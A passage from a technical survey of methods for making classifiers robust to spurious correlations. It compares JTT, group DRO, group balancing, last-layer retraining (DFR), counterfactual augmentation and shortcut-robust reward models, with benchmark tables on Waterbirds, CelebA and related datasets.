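More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT works partly by balancing the classes. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it hardly matters which images JTT picks within a group.

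JTT improved on ERM on all four benchmarks and closed about three quarters of the gap to group DRO, as these worst-group accuracies from Liu and colleagues show:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The near-tie on CivilComments is weak evidence for JTT because simply balancing the labels does about as well there, as Liu and colleagues note. JTT also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%.

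All of these scores depend on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ERM's scores in the table. JTT is especially sensitive to the length of the first training run. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, but shorter and longer runs gave less informative error sets. Average accuracy is little help in finding this range because it tends to favour long training and weak regularization.

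The validation set can be small. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images) was enough to reach 86.9%, though a twentieth gave only 76.0%.

### Simple balancing does about as well

If JTT works by changing the proportions of the groups, a simpler way of changing them might work as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested subsampling, which discards examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest, and reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws from each class or group equally often. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and used a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

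| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Subsampled classes | no | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighted classes | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighted groups | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
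| Subsampled groups | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

JTT's average lead over ERM shrank from 16 points in its own paper to 0.6 here, mostly because the ERM baseline was much better tuned. Having to tune six settings in the same 50 trials may have lowered JTT's scores somewhat, and its CelebA score varied a lot between runs. But reweighting the classes, which needs no first model, matched or beat JTT on every benchmark, within the margin of error.

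Subsampling the groups does as well as group DRO on Waterbirds while training on only 224 of the 4,795 images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the classes. Only the most extreme examples determine where such a classifier's boundary lies. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, which skews the boundary at the smaller group's expense, and discarding data restores the balance. Subsampling makes no difference for data with no tails, such as uniformly distributed data.

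Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, subsampling groups lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting groups. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theory, because subsampling changes which examples the model has to fit.

Group DRO kept a lead of more than eight points over balancing on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing does worse there because negation words help with only a small part of the data, so removing the correlation completely does more harm than good.

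The results also show that group labels are most useful in the validation set. With no group labels, ERM tuned by average accuracy reached 57.9% accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the benchmarks. Labels in the training set alone raised this to 65.6% with group DRO and 68.4% with subsampled groups, while labels in the validation set alone raised it to 73.5% with plain ERM. If only a small set can be labeled, it is therefore better used for model selection than for training.

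### Inferring the groups

Many later methods are designed to infer group labels more accurately than JTT does. Two of them, SSA and GIC, predict a group for each training example and use group DRO as part of their training. In the 2026 optimal transport comparison, they scored 89.8% and 89.4% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO with true labels (89.3%). On Waterbirds they scored 89.0% and 86.3%, compared with 90.6% for group DRO. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the accuracy of inferred labels for minority groups fell as low as 20%.

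Those methods still use group labels for validation. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use no group labels at all. Their network sends correctly classified training examples to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, trains a classifier for each, and can repeat the split. They choose its settings by the lowest accuracy among the inferred groups. This gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, better than JTT's published scores. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails when the exceptions are easy to learn.

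Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids the delicate choice of when to stop training the first model. Kumar trains it fully, then blurs each training image and records whether the prediction changes. Blurring should change the prediction more easily for an exception the model has memorised than for an image it classifies by a general rule. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the minority images but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Rebalancing with groups inferred this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The evidence so far comes from a single run on one dataset.

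Wrong labels are a problem for any method that emphasises high losses, because mislabelled examples also have high losses. When 30% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. The optimal transport method instead gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of minority examples with the same label in a validation set. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, its features don't resemble those of real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. This method still scored 85.3% with 30% of the labels flipped, but it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels.

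### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to multimodal reward models. A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and developers use the scores to train the system or to pick its best answer. The models in this study take an image, a question and two answers, and should give the higher score to the answer that people or other AI systems preferred.

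The shortcut is to ignore the image. Li and colleagues trained models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but 68.1% across the six pairings of different datasets. Models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on their own datasets, so the text alone was nearly enough to match the original accuracy there. In one dataset, the developers had made the bad answers by inserting errors into good ones, which often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could detect those descriptions without using the image.

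Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and weights each example by

text-only loss / (text-only loss + main model's loss)

If the text-only loss is 0.9 and the main model's is 0.3, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only loss is 0.1 instead, the weight falls to 0.25. Examples that are hard to classify from the text alone therefore get more weight. Unlike JTT, the method recalculates the weights throughout training. The user also doesn't have to choose when to stop training the helper model, because it has no access to the image and so depends on the shortcut. The method needs no group labels, but the user must know that the shortcut is in the text.

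Average accuracy over the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The new models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. On a general test of visual skills, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without any selection, 39.9 when one standard reward model chose its answers, and 44.5 when that reward model was trained with reweighting.

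## Last-layer retraining and data augmentation

Group DRO and Just Train Twice train a whole network with more weight on the exceptions to the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary, because the network has usually already learned the core features and just gives them too little weight in its last layer.

They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation, then tested each one on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background.

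| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained on no images of birds on the wrong background, and it classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. When the backgrounds were removed from the test images, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds.

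Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", and a waterbird in a forest gets +2 for the bird and −3 for the trees. The total is −1, so the network misclassifies the image as "landbird". Halving the weight of the background raises the total to +0.5, which corrects the classification without the network having to learn anything new about birds.

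These networks had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half, the spurious feature, was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, was a digit from a harder pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, all the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to their features could still recover the digits and the clothes, but not the cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, it could recover those too. The claim therefore fails when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

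### Deep feature reweighting

The resulting method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep all of its smallest group, and draw equally many examples from every other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression.

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the last step is

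minimise over w and b: (1/m) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the network's representation of example i, m is the number of balanced examples, and w holds one weight per feature. The second term is a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set has 532, while the network computes 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights. The only hyperparameter that needs tuning is λ.

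| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs no group labels for the training set. The comparison isn't quite even, since DFR fits its last layer to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to improve the model.

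The method works less well if it refits the last layer to examples the network has already seen. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method at the same time and attribute this to memorisation in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. On Waterbirds, the network's features separated minority images from majority images more clearly when it had not trained on them. Their version applies group DRO to the last layer alone, which has too few parameters to memorise much.

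### When one neuron responds to both features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into some malignant images so that the validation and test sets would include malignant lesions with patches.

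| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the group where ERM did worst rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%. The patches also may not have misled the ERM model much, since it missed malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and this imbalance may explain more of the model's errors than the patches do.

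Le and colleagues then used heatmaps to see which parts of an image activated individual neurons. DFR had discarded some neurons that responded mainly to patches and kept some that responded only to lesions. It had also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change the weight given to such a neuron, but it can't separate the two responses. The researchers caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

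*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) presents a possible remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes the features in a larger set of neurons, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the features from those neurons. Ahsan and colleagues measure how strongly each of these neurons correlates with the presence of the shortcut and set the 1% most correlated to zero. The original last layer then classifies the reconstructed features.

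On skin images, this raised a ResNet-50 network's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% with only 25 labelled images per group. With the same labels, DFR lowered it to 20.6%, and it needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. But the advantage depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, DFR scored 58.4% on Waterbirds with 25 labels per group and the autoencoder method scored 41.2%.

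### Retraining with fewer group labels

Other variants try to avoid the group-balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, hold back 20% of the training data and train an ERM model on the rest. They then refit its last layer to the held-back examples, weighting each in proportion to

exp(−γ × p) / (number of held-back examples in its class)

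where p is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.10 gets about 42 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training set range from 1% to 73%.

Unlike Just Train Twice, this method does not depend on stopping the first model's training early, because that model is not trained on the held-back examples. Qiu and colleagues still use group labels to choose γ.

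LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that balancing only the classes gives much of DFR's benefit. It averaged 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing. Balancing the classes also helps to balance the groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training set, but 2.9% if blond and non-blond people count equally. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes balances the groups completely. Class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it scored 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR.

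To close that gap, LaBonte and colleagues adjust the last layer using held-out examples on which the finished model and an early-stopped copy disagree. This raised the CelebA score to 83.9%. The method can work with as few as 20 class labels from the held-out set, though it needs some group labels for model selection.

They split the training set in two, trained on one part and refitted the last layer on the other with balanced classes. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points, even though both parts had the same shortage of minority examples. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the gain arose because ERM squeezes the features of each class together in the training data but not in held-out data, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining was no better than ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, and worst-group accuracy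 rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. They conclude that class-balanced retraining and Qiu and colleagues' weighting both work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. Last-layer retraining is then largely a way to balance data with little compute, and it needs enough minority examples to do so.

### Removing a feature by varying it

Data augmentation can create examples that break a spurious correlation by altering training examples and keeping their labels. If a feature varies at random, it no longer predicts the label. In Colored MNIST, for instance, one could recolour every digit red or green with equal probability. Colour would then match the label half the time, and only the digit's shape would help predict it.

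The user has to know which feature to vary and be sure that it is irrelevant to the task. Random recolouring, for example, would ruin a model meant to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images of objects with random backgrounds. The network became better at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds but slightly worse on the original photographs, where the background helps predict the object.

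Stylized ImageNet allows a direct comparison between augmentation with full training and last-layer retraining. Robert Geirhos and colleagues created it in 2018 by redrawing ImageNet photographs in other styles, which removes the original textures but keeps the shapes. They measured reliance on shape with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The shape score in the table is the percentage of answers that follow the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50:

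| Training | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Whole network, stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only, stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only, both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Training the whole network on stylized images increases its reliance on shape by far the most, but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost 16 points. Refitting only the last layer on the same stylized images achieves about a fifth of that increase and still lowers accuracy by 11 points. When stylized and ordinary images are mixed, the two approaches give similar results, and refitting takes only minutes on a single graphics processor. Reweighting existing features can thus replace full training when a modest change is enough, but a network has to learn different features to rely mainly on shape.

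### Editing only the suspected feature

Counterfactual augmentation edits an image so that only the suspected feature changes, and adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. One version, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses the biased model to find that feature:

1. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training image until the model changes its answer.
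2. A teacher, such as a human expert, checks whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The model trains further on the enlarged set.

Suppose a model has learned to recognise smiles by a bold watermark in the corner of the photograph. The generator may then change the model's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark and leaving the mouth alone. The teacher still labels the face as not smiling, so the training set gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. The method can therefore work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the correlation. It needs no group labels, but it needs a reliable teacher and a good image generator.

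Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared CFKD with DFR and group DRO in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). They ran nine tests on five image datasets, including tissue samples whose colour depends on the hospital. In eight of the tests, each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. They ran DFR and group DRO once with true group labels and again with labels inferred by clustering heatmaps of the model's decisions. The clustering gave usable labels in only five tests. Averaging their worst-group accuracies gives the following:

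| Group labels | Tests | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | all nine | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| True | the five with usable inferred labels | 22.3% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 64.1% |
| Inferred | the same five | 22.3% | 38.6% | 48.7% | 64.1% |

The set-up favoured CFKD, which led by a large margin. Its teacher, a model trained on balanced data, gave it information that the other methods lacked. DFR had to refit its last layer to 32 images that the network had already seen and usually classified perfectly, so there was little error to correct. In the one test with more data, on ovarian follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and the highest worst-group accuracy of the three, at 70.8%. Group DRO started from the finished biased models instead of training its own. Bender also helped create CFKD.

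CFKD failed on one version of the tissue data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging the edited images takes expert knowledge.

If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models is partly luck. In one test, group DRO scored 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with inferred labels, even though many of the inferred labels for the minority groups were wrong.

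### Training on many shortcuts at once

The methods so far deal with one known task and usually one shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* covers 124 natural correlations that can mislead vision-language models, such as the one between ski poles and skiing, which can make a walker with poles seem to be skiing. The paper starts with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. The paper then compares generated images with and without each feature, and keeps the cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

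On the 124 real images, the best of the 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores partly reflect how the images were chosen, since the selection started from errors made by GPT-4o, which scored only 15.3%. On the generated images with misleading features, the best score was 51.5%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

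Models were then fine-tuned on some of the correlations and tested on others. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Fine-tuning data | Real images, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary images | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real misleading images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

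Training on some correlations clearly helped with unseen ones, while fine-tuning on ordinary images did not. The generated images work much like counterfactual augmentation, since each adds a misleading feature to a scene without changing the right answer. But the largest gain came with a 14-point drop on ordinary questions. Because the misleading feature in these images suggests a wrong answer, the model may partly have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which would lower its accuracy when that answer is right.
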